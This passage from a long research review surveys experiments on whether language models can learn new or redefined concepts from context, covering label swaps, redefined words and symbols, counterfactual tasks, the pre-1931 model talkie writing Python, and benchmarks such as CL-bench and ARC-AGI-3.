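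The hidden states for words in the walk reflected the grid, but those for the same words in the example pairs reflected it less well. This suggests that the process broke down when the map did not fully carry over to the example pairs, where the model needed it. Lepori and colleagues propose that training or direct intervention could help by making the map available to earlier layers. This makes sense because attention in each layer uses what the same layer computed for earlier tokens. If the map forms only in the late layers, few layers remain in which to use it.

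### GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and written reasoning

Models that reason in writing can instead write down which words are neighbours, reconstruct the grid as text and consult that text. The map would then be in the context, so it would not matter whether the hidden states held a usable one.

Lepori and colleagues gave the task to GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 1,500-token walks on grids and 1,500 pairs of neighbours on lines. Some of these models partly succeeded on lines with the one-step and two-step rules, and many did much better than the open models, but the tested models' accuracy collapsed on grids.

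The researchers looked for the cause in the two Gemini models. Both reached ceiling accuracy when the prompt described the grid, so they had no trouble with the rule. The researchers then showed them 1,000 walks and asked them to identify the structure behind each one. The models usually gave a correct general description, such as a 4-by-4 grid, but a description could be scored as correct even if it placed none of the words correctly. Giving the models the grid's dimensions and explaining that the examples map one position to another improved their accuracy but did not make it perfect.

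Written reasoning had mixed effects. Limiting Gemini 2.5 Pro to 128 tokens of reasoning often reduced its accuracy, but Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes did much better with no reasoning, especially at continuing walks on lines. Lepori and colleagues speculate that without written reasoning, Flash had to rely on its hidden states, which may have been more accurate than its written reasoning. They could not inspect these models' hidden states, and they list the unclear relation between written reasoning and internal representations as a limitation. They also offer no tested remedy for inert representations.

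### Demonstrations from other maps

In September 2026, Matsutani and colleagues reported that a frozen model can make more use of such a map if it first sees how to do the task. Their prompts began with up to 32 solved problems, each with its own walk, example pairs and answer. The solved problems used the same shape of map as the final one but placed the words differently, so the model could not copy an answer from them. (Lepori and colleagues had tried a similar idea with three rounds on one unchanged map, and accuracy stayed poor.)

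Accuracy on the two-step rule improved for every model tested, including small Qwen3 models and several models from 2026. GPT-6.1-Terra exceeded 80% with 32 solved problems. The solved problems helped even when they came from maps of a different shape.

Much of the gain came from elimination. When Matsutani and colleagues shuffled the words of the final walk, which destroyed the information about neighbours, the Qwen3 models did almost as well as before. They had apparently learned from the solved problems that the answer is a word not yet used in the pairs. But the closed models, GPT-6.1-Terra, Gemini-3.8-Flash and Qwen3.7-Plus, did clearly worse on shuffled walks. They also chose the right word from the three remaining candidates more often when given more solved problems. Elimination cannot explain either result, so these models must have used information about the map.

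The open models' hidden states help explain the improvement. Adding the solved problems barely changed the normalised energy of the words in the walk, so the map itself was no better. The energy fell for the words in the example pairs, which means the map now carried over to them more fully. Relative to erasing random directions, erasing the map from the Qwen3 models' hidden states also did more damage with the solved problems than without them. A change in the context alone can therefore make an inert representation at least partly usable.

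Matsutani and colleagues told the closed models to answer without explanation, turned reasoning off or set it to low, and limited replies to 16 tokens. The results therefore don't show whether a 2026 model that reasons at length would still fail on grids as GPT-5 did.

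## Giving familiar words and symbols new meanings

In the hidden-map experiments, most of the words had ordinary meanings that were irrelevant to the task. Only the scrambled days of the week conflicted with something the model had already learned, and in that case the usual order stayed dominant in the hidden states. Other experiments create this kind of conflict on purpose by giving a familiar word or symbol a new meaning. They apply the third of the four tests, whether a concept holds against an older meaning, so they are most directly relevant to revised concepts, for which the model must drop old inferences.

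### A week of five days

Suppose a document states, "In this text, a week is five days." This one-line definition affects much of what a reader knows about weeks.

| Question | Usual answer | Answer under the new definition |
|---|---|---|
| How many days are in a week? | 7 | 5 |
| How long is a three-week course? | 21 days | 15 days |
| How many full weeks are in a 365-day year? | 52 | 73 |
| How many weeks does a typical pregnancy last? | about 40 | about 56 |
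| How many days does a typical pregnancy last? | about 280 | about 280 |
| How many hours are in a day? | 24 | 24 |

The number of days in a pregnancy and the number of hours in a day must stay the same, because the document changes only the meaning of a word.

A model can answer the question about days in a week by copying "five" from the document. For the three-week course, it only has to replace "week" with "five days". The question about weeks of pregnancy is harder, because the document doesn't mention pregnancy and the model has probably seen "40 weeks" thousands of times. It has to convert the remembered 40 weeks into 280 days and divide by five. A model that answers "40" has used the old definition, even if it can repeat the new one when asked. A model could also wrongly apply the new definition to the old figure, multiplying 40 by five and concluding that a pregnancy lasts 200 days.

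*Local substitution* means replacing a word with its new meaning wherever it appears in the text at hand, and otherwise carrying on as before. *Connected revision* also applies the change to affected facts and rules that the text doesn't mention, and leaves everything else alone. It is sometimes unclear which facts should change. For example, when "week" is redefined as five days, a fortnight becomes ten days if it means two weeks, but stays at fourteen if it means fourteen nights.

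Even a reader who gets every row of the table right may only have attached the word "week" to a new composite concept, a period of five days. A real calendar reform would also affect weekends, wages and school timetables, which no conversion formula covers. To revise the concept of a week, a reader must therefore revise these connected ideas too, and a few correct conversions do not show that the reader has done so.

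### Reviews with their labels swapped

In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues tested whether examples in a prompt could make a model use labels against their usual meaning. In one task, the prompt labeled every positive review "negative" and every negative review "positive", and the model then had to label a new review. They used six tasks with two labels each, including spotting hate speech and duplicate questions, and gave 16 examples per label.

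Wei and colleagues scored the answers against the ordinary labels, so a low score after swapped examples means the model followed them. A model that normally gets 90% right and then swaps every answer would score 10%. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with correct examples to 22.5% with swapped ones, so it swapped most of its answers. Google's PaLM models got as low as 31%. The original GPT-3 fell only to about 50%, the level of guessing, and small models hardly changed their answers. Wei and colleagues concluded that the ability to override an old meaning appears as models get larger.

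Training models to follow instructions made them worse at learning new meanings for familiar labels. Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM with such training, never scored below 50% against the original labels, even when the examples swapped them. But when the labels were "foo" and "bar" instead, Flan-PaLM did better than PaLM, by 9.6 percentage points at the smallest size. It could learn an arbitrary pairing from examples, so the old meaning of the labels seems to have been the obstacle.

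Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, repeated the test on eight open models with 1 to 12 billion weights and reports that they never override the meaning of a label. The reported override rate is exactly zero only because it counts answers that match both the true label and the swapped one, which no answer can do. The rate of agreement with the swapped labels is the informative measure. On a standard set of film reviews, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct agreed with them 52.6% of the time after eight examples, so its answers were split about evenly between the two meanings.

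Eight examples are few compared with the 32 that Wei and colleagues gave, and the effect was still growing at eight. On the review tasks, a single swapped example lowered Llama's accuracy by 5 to 10 points, and eight lowered it by more than 40. More examples might have led Llama to follow the swapped labels, though they would probably not have made those labels as easy to use as ordinary ones. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) compared ordinary and swapped labels at the largest number of examples it used for each model and task, and the models usually still did significantly worse with swapped labels.

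All these experiments measure local substitution. A model can classify a review in the ordinary way and then write the opposite label, without changing its concept of a positive review. In Krishna Kumar's version, the prompt also asked for the review's sentiment without mentioning that the labels were swapped, so a reader could reasonably have thought the examples were mistakes.

### π as 462

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports the results of the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest for tasks that larger models do worse than smaller ones. One winning entry, Redefine, has 1,244 questions in which the prompt states a new meaning for a symbol or word. One question redefines π as 462, asks for its first digit and offers the answers 4 and 3. Human checkers agreed with the intended answer on every question in a sample.

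The trends were noisy, but in every series of models the largest did worse than the smallest. In more than half of the series, the largest model scored 50% or lower, no better than guessing. McKenzie and colleagues think larger models rely more on what they learned in training when the prompt contradicts it.

*The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (2023) found the same trend in program code. The prompt begins with a line of Python that swaps the names of the built-in functions `len`, which measures length, and `print`, which displays text. After the swap, the correct way to display the length of x is `len(print(x))`. Large models preferred the usual `print(len(x))`, which is now wrong.

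These results seem to contradict the experiments with swapped labels, where larger models did better. The number of examples may explain the difference. Wei and colleagues gave 32 examples of the new usage, while Redefine gave a single statement with no examples, mostly to models not trained to follow instructions. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) supports this explanation. Adding one worked example to the prompt ended the steady decline with model size on all eleven of the contest's winning tasks. Scores either levelled out or fell and then recovered in the largest models. Larger models may be better able to use a new meaning but need more evidence that they should.

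A later study suggests that the problem outlasted these early models. *Pitfalls of Scale* (Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2025) gave new values to well-known physical constants and units of measurement. Larger models again performed worse, and they were also more confident in their wrong answers. Prompt wording and answer format affected the results, but neither stopped models from falling back on memorised values.

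The question about the first digit of π requires only local substitution, because the prompt contains the answer. If a model still gets it wrong, that is strong evidence that the old meaning interferes. A correct answer would show very little about revision, because the model would not have to work out any consequences of the new meaning, such as what happens to the area of a circle.

### Arithmetic in base 9 and a rotated compass

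Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, used longer tasks, in which a changed condition affects several steps. They took 11 tasks that models could do under the usual conditions and changed one condition in each. They also asked a simple control question to check that the model had understood the change.

For example, addition in base 9 uses only the digits 0 to 8, and a column carries when it reaches nine. To add 27 and 35, one starts with 7 + 5, which is twelve, or one nine and three, so one writes 3 and carries 1 to get 63. A model that carries at ten, as in base 10, gets 62. The control question is which number comes after a given one, such as 30 after 28.

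The table shows the percentage of correct answers from GPT-4, in its version of March 2023, when it reasoned in writing.

| Task and change | Usual condition | Changed condition | Control question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition, in base 9 | 98.2 | 38.6 | 90.0 |
| Placing three objects by compass direction, with the compass turned 180° | 98.0 | 9.0 | 100.0 |
| Working out what a Python program does, with positions counted from 1 instead of 0 | 73.5 | 24.8 | 90.9 |
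| Judging whether a chess opening is legal, with knights and bishops swapped | 87.8 | 53.6 | 100.0 |
| Drawing logical conclusions, from premises that contradict common sense | 98.8 | 82.7 | 97.4 |

The compass result is the clearest real case of the failure illustrated by the five-day week. GPT-4 stated the new directions correctly every time, but placed all three objects correctly in only 9% of cases. In the chess task, knowing the new starting position barely raised its score above the 50% expected from guessing.

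Familiarity with a base had a large effect on GPT-4's accuracy. Without written steps, it got 82.3% of sums right in base 8 and 23.4% in base 9. Base 9 is closer to ordinary arithmetic, but base 8 is common in computing and so probably in the training text. Adding 16 worked sums to the prompt raised GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 from 38.6% to 88.4%, still below its accuracy in base 10.

The older meaning did not override the new one in every model. Google's PaLM-2 placed the objects correctly about as often with the compass turned 180° (91%) as with the usual one (84%), but much less often with the compass turned 90° (38%). Wu and colleagues suggest that such differences may come from each model's training data.

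Wu and colleagues also separate changes that a model can undo with a simple mapping from those that alter how the task works. If "headphones" replaces "dogs" in a familiar argument in the logic task, a model could swap the words back and recall the old answer, which is local substitution. In the Python task, a model can't just subtract one from every position, because Python also has dictionaries, which look up entries by name or key rather than by position. GPT-4 lost 16 points on the logic task and almost 50 on the Python task, but the tasks differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

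Most of these changes therefore require more than substitution, but each affects only one task. To add in base 9, a model has to carry at nine instead of ten, but nothing else it has learned about numbers has to change. Base 9 is also a familiar idea that it could have learned from a mathematics textbook.

### When "letter" means "mouse"

*Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (Goworek and Dubossarsky, 2026), the most direct recent study of redefined words, measures substitution almost exclusively. The study paired 30 common words in every possible order, giving 870 redefinitions, and tested them on the open model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. In the paper's example, the prompt tells the model to interpret "letter" as "mouse" and then asks it to continue "The cat chased the tiny gray". Averaged over all the pairs, the redefinition raised the probability of the substituted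 word ("letter" in the example) from 0% to 59% and lowered the probability of the ordinary word ("mouse") from 18% to 2%.

Adding the sentence "The mouse eats crumbs" after the redefinition made the model prefer "mouse" again. The same sentence had little effect in prompts without a redefinition. Adding "The letter eats crumbs", which follows the new usage, barely changed the model's preference for "letter".

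This result doesn't show that the model's grasp of the new meaning is fragile. The instruction tells the model how to *read* the word "letter" but doesn't forbid the word "mouse". "The cat chased the tiny gray mouse" is therefore still acceptable, and the inserted sentence is a reminder of that. Arguably, the model had already gone beyond the instruction when it wrote "letter". On a subset of 56 pairs, Goworek and Dubossarsky also told the model to change only how it interpreted the words, not how it produced them. The overall pattern stayed the same, which suggests that the model was exchanging one word for another. The researchers caution that their measure cannot separate a change of meaning from a change in word choice.

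### Changes that have to spread

Two other studies come nearer to connected revision, although both change facts rather than the meanings of words. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Use the Scale They Are Given* (2026) used 159 questions about moving objects to test eight models that take both images and text. Each question supplies one measurement from the scene, such as a size or a speed, and asks for another. The study multiplied the supplied measurement by factors from 0.01 to 100. The answer should change by the same factor, because if a ball in a clip is ten times as wide as it looks, it also rolls ten times as far.

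All eight models changed their answers too little. Multiplying the supplied figure by *k* multiplied the answer by about *k* to the power *s*, where *s* should be 1. For four of the models, *s* was typically about 0.7, so a tenfold change in the figure changed the answer only fivefold. Across the models, *s* was 0.42 for ordinary internet footage and 0.93 for clips with the background removed, so the same tenfold change would change the answer about 2.6-fold and 8.5-fold respectively. This is probably because a familiar background suggests a usual size, and the models compromise between that size and the one in the prompt. Two of the models could state the factor by which the outcome should change when asked for it alone, but they did not apply the same law when they had to answer in units such as metres.

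*Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) tests whether models can combine a changed fact in the prompt with knowledge that the prompt leaves out. A question of this type might ask which country a visitor to the Eiffel Tower would be in if the tower stood in Rome. The model has to set aside its stored knowledge that the tower is in Paris but still use its stored knowledge that Rome is in Italy. State-of-the-art models at the time could struggle with such questions. Further training on the task did not always fix this, so an unclear prompt was probably not the only cause.

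This is connected revision over a single link. Changing a concept such as weight or week affects many links at once, some of which must change while others stay the same. None of the experiments here tests a model on a whole network of such links.

### Reasoning models and the failures that persist

Long written reasoning did not help models handle altered conditions in *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025), even though a model can use it to copy out the new condition and check each step against it. The paper tested 23 models on elementary-school problems whose conditions had been changed. The scores of the strongest, including the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini-high, often dropped by more than 60%. These reasoning models did better than models without long reasoning on the original problems, but no better on the altered ones. Taking the best of five attempts did not restore their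 scores.

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, found similar behaviour on competition mathematics problems and well-known puzzles that they had changed so that the usual method no longer works. The models often overrode clearly stated conditions and returned to the familiar solution. One pattern the researchers describe is "input distrust", in which a model treats an unusual condition as a misprint. The model may still understand the condition, so some of these failures could be misplaced corrections rather than failures to reason with something new.

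Of the failures first reported in 2022 and 2023, the inability to follow swapped labels has proved the least general. The largest models of the time had already mostly overcome it, and it is still clearest in small models given few examples. The tendency to accept a new condition and then work from the old one has lasted longer. It appeared in GPT-4 in 2023, in reasoning models in 2025 and, in a milder form, in the image models tested in 2026.

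Nobody appears to have published results for the leading language models of late 2026 on swapped labels, on Redefine, or on Wu and colleagues' tasks. Those models are far better at mathematics than GPT-4 was, and may well add correctly in base 9. But Wu and colleagues released their test data in 2023, so a high score could also come from training on that data.

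## A model trained on text from before 1931 writes Python

One way around this problem is to test a model on material newer than anything in its training text. Researchers have begun to train *vintage* or historical models, which learn only from text written before a chosen year. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe one with 13 billion weights, trained on 260 billion tokens of pre-1931 English from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and case law. They chose that cutoff because works published before 1931 are out of copyright in the United States.

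They also trained a twin of talkie on FineWeb, a large collection of modern web pages. The twin has the same design and used the same amount of computation in training.

### Why old text gives a cleaner test

Text from before 1931 predates both Alan Turing's founding paper on computation, published in 1936, and Python, which first appeared in 1991. A web-trained model has processed huge numbers of programs, so it could recognise loops and functions even in a newly invented programming language. A model trained on the older text has processed no programs, and researchers know roughly which concepts that text could have contained.

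Telling a modern model to behave as if it were 1930 is not equivalent to training a model only on text from before 1931. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), a paper on using historical models to study the human mind, cites evidence that such instructions do not reliably remove later knowledge.

Text from before 1931 contains many of the ideas behind programming, in sources such as algebra textbooks, manuals on secret writing, and step-by-step recipes. In 1843 Ada Lovelace published a table of operations by which Charles Babbage's planned calculating engine could compute a series of numbers. A Python function may therefore be a new composite for talkie rather than a new primitive. But the notation is unfamiliar, and some of it conflicts with older usage. In Python, `%` gives the remainder of a division, while a reader in 1930 would have read it as "per cent".

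### The programming test

Levine and colleagues used HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems that OpenAI published in 2021. Each problem gives the first line of a function and an English description of what it should do, and the model writes the rest. Software then runs the function on test cases. The researchers put randomly chosen Python functions in the context as examples, gave the model 100 attempts at each problem, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt passed.

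The researchers tested several pairs of models. In each pair, one "vintage" model was trained on text from before 1931 and the other on text from the web. Training runs used roughly 10¹⁹ to 10²² arithmetic operations. The vintage models solved far fewer problems than the web-trained models, and their scores rose slowly but steadily with training compute. The scale on the researchers' chart ends at 25%, so even the web-trained models apparently solved no more than about a quarter of the problems. Every correct program from a vintage model was either a single line, such as one that adds two inputs, or a small change to an example in the context.

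The gap between the twins shows how much it helps to have programs in the training text. It does not measure how much the vintage models learned from the context, because the web-trained models already knew some Python. A better way to measure that would be to give the same vintage model the problems without examples, or with scrambled examples, and see how far its score fell. Levine and colleagues did not report such a comparison.

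Some of the gap may also come from talkie being a weaker model in general. It does worse than its twin on knowledge tests, although about half of that difference disappears when the researchers leave out questions that would be anachronistic in 1930. The two models perform similarly on basic language understanding and numeracy, so trouble with plain English or simple arithmetic is unlikely to explain the programming scores.

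Allowing 100 attempts makes rare successes count for a lot. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰

This is 9.5% when *p* is 0.1%, and 63% when *p* is 1%. A model that gets a program wrong 99 times out of 100 will therefore usually receive credit for it. The method is good for detecting a faint ability, but a high score would not mean that the model's programs are reliable.

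### Turning a plus into a minus

The most interesting success is a program that undoes a cipher. The problem itself included a function that moves every letter five places along the alphabet, so that *a* becomes *f* and *y* wraps around to *d*. talkie had to write the function that restores the original text. The core of the given function is

`chr(((ord(ch) + 5 - ord("a")) % 26) + ord("a"))`

and talkie changed one character:

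`chr(((ord(ch) - 5 - ord("a")) % 26) + ord("a"))`

`ord` converts a letter to its code number and `chr` converts a number back to a letter. The table follows one letter through both versions.

| Step | Encoding *y* | Decoding *d* |
|---|---|---|
| Code number of the letter | 121 | 100 |
| Add 5, or subtract 5 | 126 | 95 |
| Subtract 97, the code number of *a* | 29 | −2 |
| Take the remainder after division by 26 | 3 | 24 |
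| Add 97 | 100 | 121 |
| Resulting letter | *d* | *y* |

Levine and colleagues think this success suggests an understanding of inverse functions. The description specified only that the input was encoded text and the function should return the decoded text. A model that has learned that decoding reverses encoding and subtraction reverses addition would make this change. It could have learned both from old books, in which case it applied familiar concepts in a notation it had seen only in the context.

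But a model that copied the line with occasional errors could produce the same program. The core of the function contains three plus or minus signs, and flipping the right one gives the correct answer. If 3% of attempts were copies with one sign flipped at random, 1% of all attempts would be correct, and the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 63%. This explanation would be much less plausible if talkie made the correct change often, but Levine and colleagues did not publish how often it did.

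The program also works partly because of a detail of Python that talkie had little way of learning. Dividing −2 by 26 leaves a remainder of 24 in Python but −2 in some other languages, such as C, where the same change of sign would fail for the letters *a* to *e*. A correct answer therefore does not require understanding every step in the line.

A different problem could distinguish understanding from lucky copying. Suppose a function doubles a number and then adds 3, so that 10 becomes 23. To undo this, a program has to subtract 3 and then halve the result. If it keeps the original order, halving first and then subtracting 3, it gets 8.5 instead of 10. If a model solved many problems of this kind, with functions unlike those in its examples, that would be much better evidence that it can use the idea of an inverse in Python.

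### Leaks, scanning errors and a short context

It is hard to keep all later text out of the training data because some modern documents carry the wrong date and some old books have introductions or footnotes by later editors. Levine and colleagues filtered the documents with software that looks for anachronistic phrases, but some later material got through. An earlier version of talkie with 7 billion weights named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed New Deal laws. The 13-billion version can give some details of World War II, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

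Most later history does seem to be missing from talkie's training text. Levine and colleagues used talkie to calculate how improbable nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events were. The average improbability increased for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), which introduces a historical model called TypewriterLM, applied a similar measure to 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. Improbability began to rise around the cut-off dates of the historical models it tested. However, these averages would hardly change if a few hundred pages of computer code had slipped into the training text.

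Even a small leak of code would matter, because the programming scores are so low. The scores rise slowly with training compute, which fits the idea that larger models learn more from the examples in their context. But larger models would probably also learn more from a few stray programs in their training text. Searching that text for code would help settle the question, and Willison (2026) quotes Levine as hoping to share the data or at least scripts to reproduce it. Researchers could also test talkie on a newly invented programming language, which could not have leaked into the training text.

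Willison also asked the chat version of talkie for a picture of a pelican on a bicycle in SVG, a format that describes images in code. It replied with a story about an SVG from 1860, apparently taking the term for a kind of picture. One exchange is weak evidence, but the reply is what one would expect from a model with no SVG in its training text. The chat version is a less clean test than the base model because Levine and colleagues used two modern models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, to grade its answers and hold practice conversations with it.

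Errors in the training text probably also lowered the scores. The software that converted scanned pages into text made many mistakes, such as turning "the people" into "^he people" in a passage from *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*. In controlled experiments with equal training compute, models trained on ordinary scans of old texts reached 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. Stray punctuation may be especially harmful for programming, because a model that has learned to ignore it must then treat every bracket in a program as significant.

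talkie's context window is also only 2,048 tokens long, according to the model card *talkie 1930 13b base hf*. That is about 1,500 words of English, enough for a few short functions but far too little for a Python textbook. Levine and colleagues taught the models by example, so their results leave open whether an explanation of what a program is would have helped.

talkie is also not a strong model by current standards, even on questions about the past. Its chat version scored 22.6 on the knowledge questions in *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent earlier periods, while Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 98.2. talkie's failures at programming are therefore poor evidence of what a more capable frozen model could learn from the same examples.

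### A retrained talkie and the missing successor

A model first trained on old text can still learn to program if its weights can change. *talkie-1930-coder* is a version of talkie trained further on 100,000 records of software agents working on programming tasks. With one attempt at each of 446 real software problems, it solved 20 on average, or 4.5%. These problems are much harder than writing a single line of code. This is not an even comparison with learning in context, though, because 100,000 records contain far more material than a window of 2,048 tokens.

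A larger vintage model would show whether the slow improvement continues. In April 2026 Levine and colleagues hoped to release one at the level of GPT-3 that summer. They also estimated that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model similar to the original ChatGPT. In mid-September their web page still described the GPT-3-level model as a future release, and no release appears to have been announced by early October. *Time Machine Experiments*, which appeared in September, lists talkie among the largest historical models.

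Several smaller models have also been trained on historical text. TypewriterLM has 7 billion weights and a training cut-off of 1913. GPT-1905 has 3.3 billion weights and was trained on about 40 billion tokens of text from before 1905. Nobody appears to have repeated the Python test with either model.

### Whether a model from 1911 could discover general relativity

GPT-1905's training text ends just before Einstein published special relativity, so researchers can ask whether a model could reach a scientific theory from text written before the theory existed. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed training a model on human knowledge up to 1911 to see whether it could arrive at general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. According to El País' *El test de Einstein* (2026), Hassabis proposed this test at an AI conference in New Delhi and expects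 a system to pass it within the next decade.

Hassabis's test demands much more than the Python test. talkie's context contained working Python functions, so the model only had to pick up a concept that other people had invented and shown to it. No text from 1911 sets out general relativity, so the model would have to form the theory itself and recognise that it was better than the alternatives. Almost every physicist alive in 1911 failed to do this, but many of them learned the theory once Einstein had published it. A model that failed Hassabis's test might likewise be able to learn general relativity from a textbook in its context. To find out, researchers would have to give the textbook to a model trained only on text up to 1911 and ask it to solve new problems.

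The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* describes an argument by Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, that language models can choose among known explanations for a surprising fact but cannot invent new ones. A doctor who matches symptoms to a disease is choosing a known explanation, while Einstein had to invent one that no existing text described. Zahavy thinks a model could probably derive general relativity from Einstein's assumptions but could not come up with the assumptions. One of his reasons is that models learn by reducing errors, and Newton's theory made hardly any. The only known anomaly was a small shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had blamed on an undiscovered planet.

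However, one reason to replace Newton's theory did not depend on new measurements. In that theory gravity acts instantly over any distance, while special relativity allows no influence to travel faster than light. A model trained on text up to 1911 could in principle identify the contradiction. Other parts of the answer were in print too. Einstein had proposed in 1907 that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects, and mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces in the nineteenth century.

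General relativity might therefore count as a composite for such a model, in the sense that a long enough text could define it in terms available in 1911. Einstein still needed years to find the right combination. Hassabis's test requires the model to find that combination itself, whereas a textbook would supply it.

talkie's training text would be a poor basis for the attempt even with an earlier cut-off, because it is mostly in English and Einstein published in German. Leaks would also be more damaging than in the Python test, since a single later footnote could give away the central idea. And the experimenters would have to write their prompts without hinting at which of the many open questions of 1911 turned out to matter.

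## Learning unfamiliar rule systems and games

Historical models such as talkie are too weak to show what a leading frozen model could learn from its context. Researchers can instead give the strongest models material invented or altered for the test. Two tests from early 2026 do this. In CL-bench, a model reads a long document, such as the law of a fictional country, and has to use what it says. In ARC-AGI-3, a model has to discover the rules and aim of a game by playing it, without any document to read.

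### Documents written to be new

For *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), specialists wrote 500 contexts, 1,899 tasks based on them, and 31,607 criteria for grading the answers. (Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* is a different test with a similar name.) The contexts average about 10,400 tokens, and the specialists spent around 20 hours on each context and its tasks. Some of the material is fictional, such as a programming language with its own syntax. Some is real but altered by the specialists, such as a changed mathematical definition. The rest is real but obscure or very recent, such as the manual for a new product.

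The contexts fall into four kinds. The table shows the share of tasks that models solved. The averages are calculated from the published scores and cover ten models that were among the leading ones at the time.

| Kind of material | Example | Tasks | GPT-5.1 | Average of ten models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain knowledge | Precedents and legal principles of a fictional country | 663 | 25.3% | 18% |
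| Rule systems | A new game or programming language | 566 | 23.7% | 17% |
| Procedures | A product manual or a workflow | 471 | 23.8% | 19% |
| Data and simulations | Measurements of electrons spiralling in a magnetic field | 199 | 18.1% | 12% |

GPT-5.1 did best overall, solving 23.7% of the tasks, and the ten models averaged 17.2%. Tasks of the last kind often require a model to find a law or pattern that the context does not state. Dou and colleagues conclude that finding a law is harder for models than applying one. Their finer breakdown is more mixed. GPT-5.1 solved 31.1% of the tasks based on experimental data, compared with 23.7% overall, and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 26.9%, compared with 21.1% overall. The low average comes from observational records, where GPT-5.1 solved 16.8%, and from simulated environments, where most models solved less than 11%.

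### A drone delivery and the all-criteria rule

In one sample task, the context is the documentation for SkyNet Logistics, an invented system for controlling delivery drones. A user wants drone D-998 to take hazardous material to Sector 4 in gusty wind, and demands that the model call `force_launch_override()` to skip the safety checks. The documentation contains no such function. Under its instructions, the model must refuse unsafe requests and offer a safe alternative that uses only documented functions.

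Google's Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused, but the alternative it offered left out `Safety_request_airspace()`, a call the documentation requires, and did not fill in the drone's number or the destination. The answer met two of the four criteria in this simplified version of the task. It scored zero because CL-bench counts a task as solved only if the answer meets every criterion. A full task has 16.6 criteria on average.

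This rule makes the scores hard to interpret because small error rates add up, as they did with long sentences in the invented languages. If the criteria were independent, GPT-5.1's score of 23.7% would mean it met each one about 92% of the time. The true figure is probably lower, since one misunderstanding can cause a model to fail several criteria at once. Even so, a model could learn most of each document and still have a low solving rate because it got a detail wrong.

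Dou and colleagues also sorted the failed answers by type of error, and an answer could have more than one. Of GPT-5.1's failed answers, 55% ignored something in the context, 62% misapplied something in it and 35% broke a formatting instruction. Stronger models tended to ignore the context less often. The misapplication rate was between 60% and 66% for all ten models, and of the three types, misapplication is the most likely sign that a model did not properly acquire a concept.

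A follow-up paper, *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026), traced about 17,500 of the requirements that answers had to meet to their source. The task or context stated 72% of them outright, and only 0.4% could not be derived from either. In the Zhuang experiments, by contrast, much of the difficulty lay in finding the right rule. The paper also tested twelve methods for helping a model retrieve, reorganise or check the material, and found limited gains over putting the whole context in the prompt. Raising GPT-5.1's reasoning effort from low to high increased its score only from 21.2% to 23.7%.

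Dou and colleagues did not test any people, so nobody knows what a careful human reader would score under the same rule.

### The check without the context

Dou and colleagues checked whether models already knew the material by asking the questions without the contexts. GPT-5.1 solved 0.9% of 1,000 sampled tasks, according to *ContextGuard* (2026), a later paper on the same test.

This shows that the tasks require the context, but it is weaker evidence that the content was absent from training, because the all-criteria rule also applies here. A model trained on most of a subject would still fail if its answer missed a format or procedure that only the context specifies. One published criterion requires the production budget of *Star Wars: The Force Awakens* as given in a source, and that figure may well have been in a model's training data.

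A context can also be new as a whole without containing a new concept. A fictional country's laws can be unfamiliar but still deal with contracts, courts and damages, concepts a model knows from real legal systems. The altered definitions are more demanding because they conflict with what the model learned in training. However, the main results are broken down by subject, not by how the specialists made the material new, so they cannot show whether models did worse when a new definition conflicted with the one they had learned.

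### Scores of later models

Results for newer models are incomplete. AnotherWrapper's *Cl Bench* (2026), a page in an index of model prices, ranks Hy3 first of only three models, with 23.8%. Hy3 comes from Tencent, whose researchers helped create the test. Wizwand's *CL-Bench*, another aggregator, lists a best score of 25.8% without naming the model.

The same research group has released a companion test, CL-bench Life. Tencent Hunyuan's *CL-bench family* describes it as 405 tasks built on messy everyday material such as group chats, personal notes and fitness records. GPT-5.5 scored 22.2%, the highest of twelve models, according to BestHub's *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Your Daily Life?*. Because the tests differ, this result is little evidence of progress on the original one.

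Nobody appears to have published CL-bench scores for Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra, two much stronger models from the summer and autumn of 2026. The 23.7% figure therefore reflects what models could do around the end of 2025 and shouldn't be taken as the current limit.

### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a set of 135 small games. Each shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. On each turn, a player can press a key, click on a cell or undo the last move, depending on the game. In the prompt, the model is told only that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win. It has to work out what the keys do, which objects matter and what counts as winning. One public game is a kind of maze with guards and moving patrols.

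Every game has several levels. The first is so easy that random key presses sometimes complete it, and later ones combine mechanics from earlier levels. The designers avoided numbers, letters, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go".

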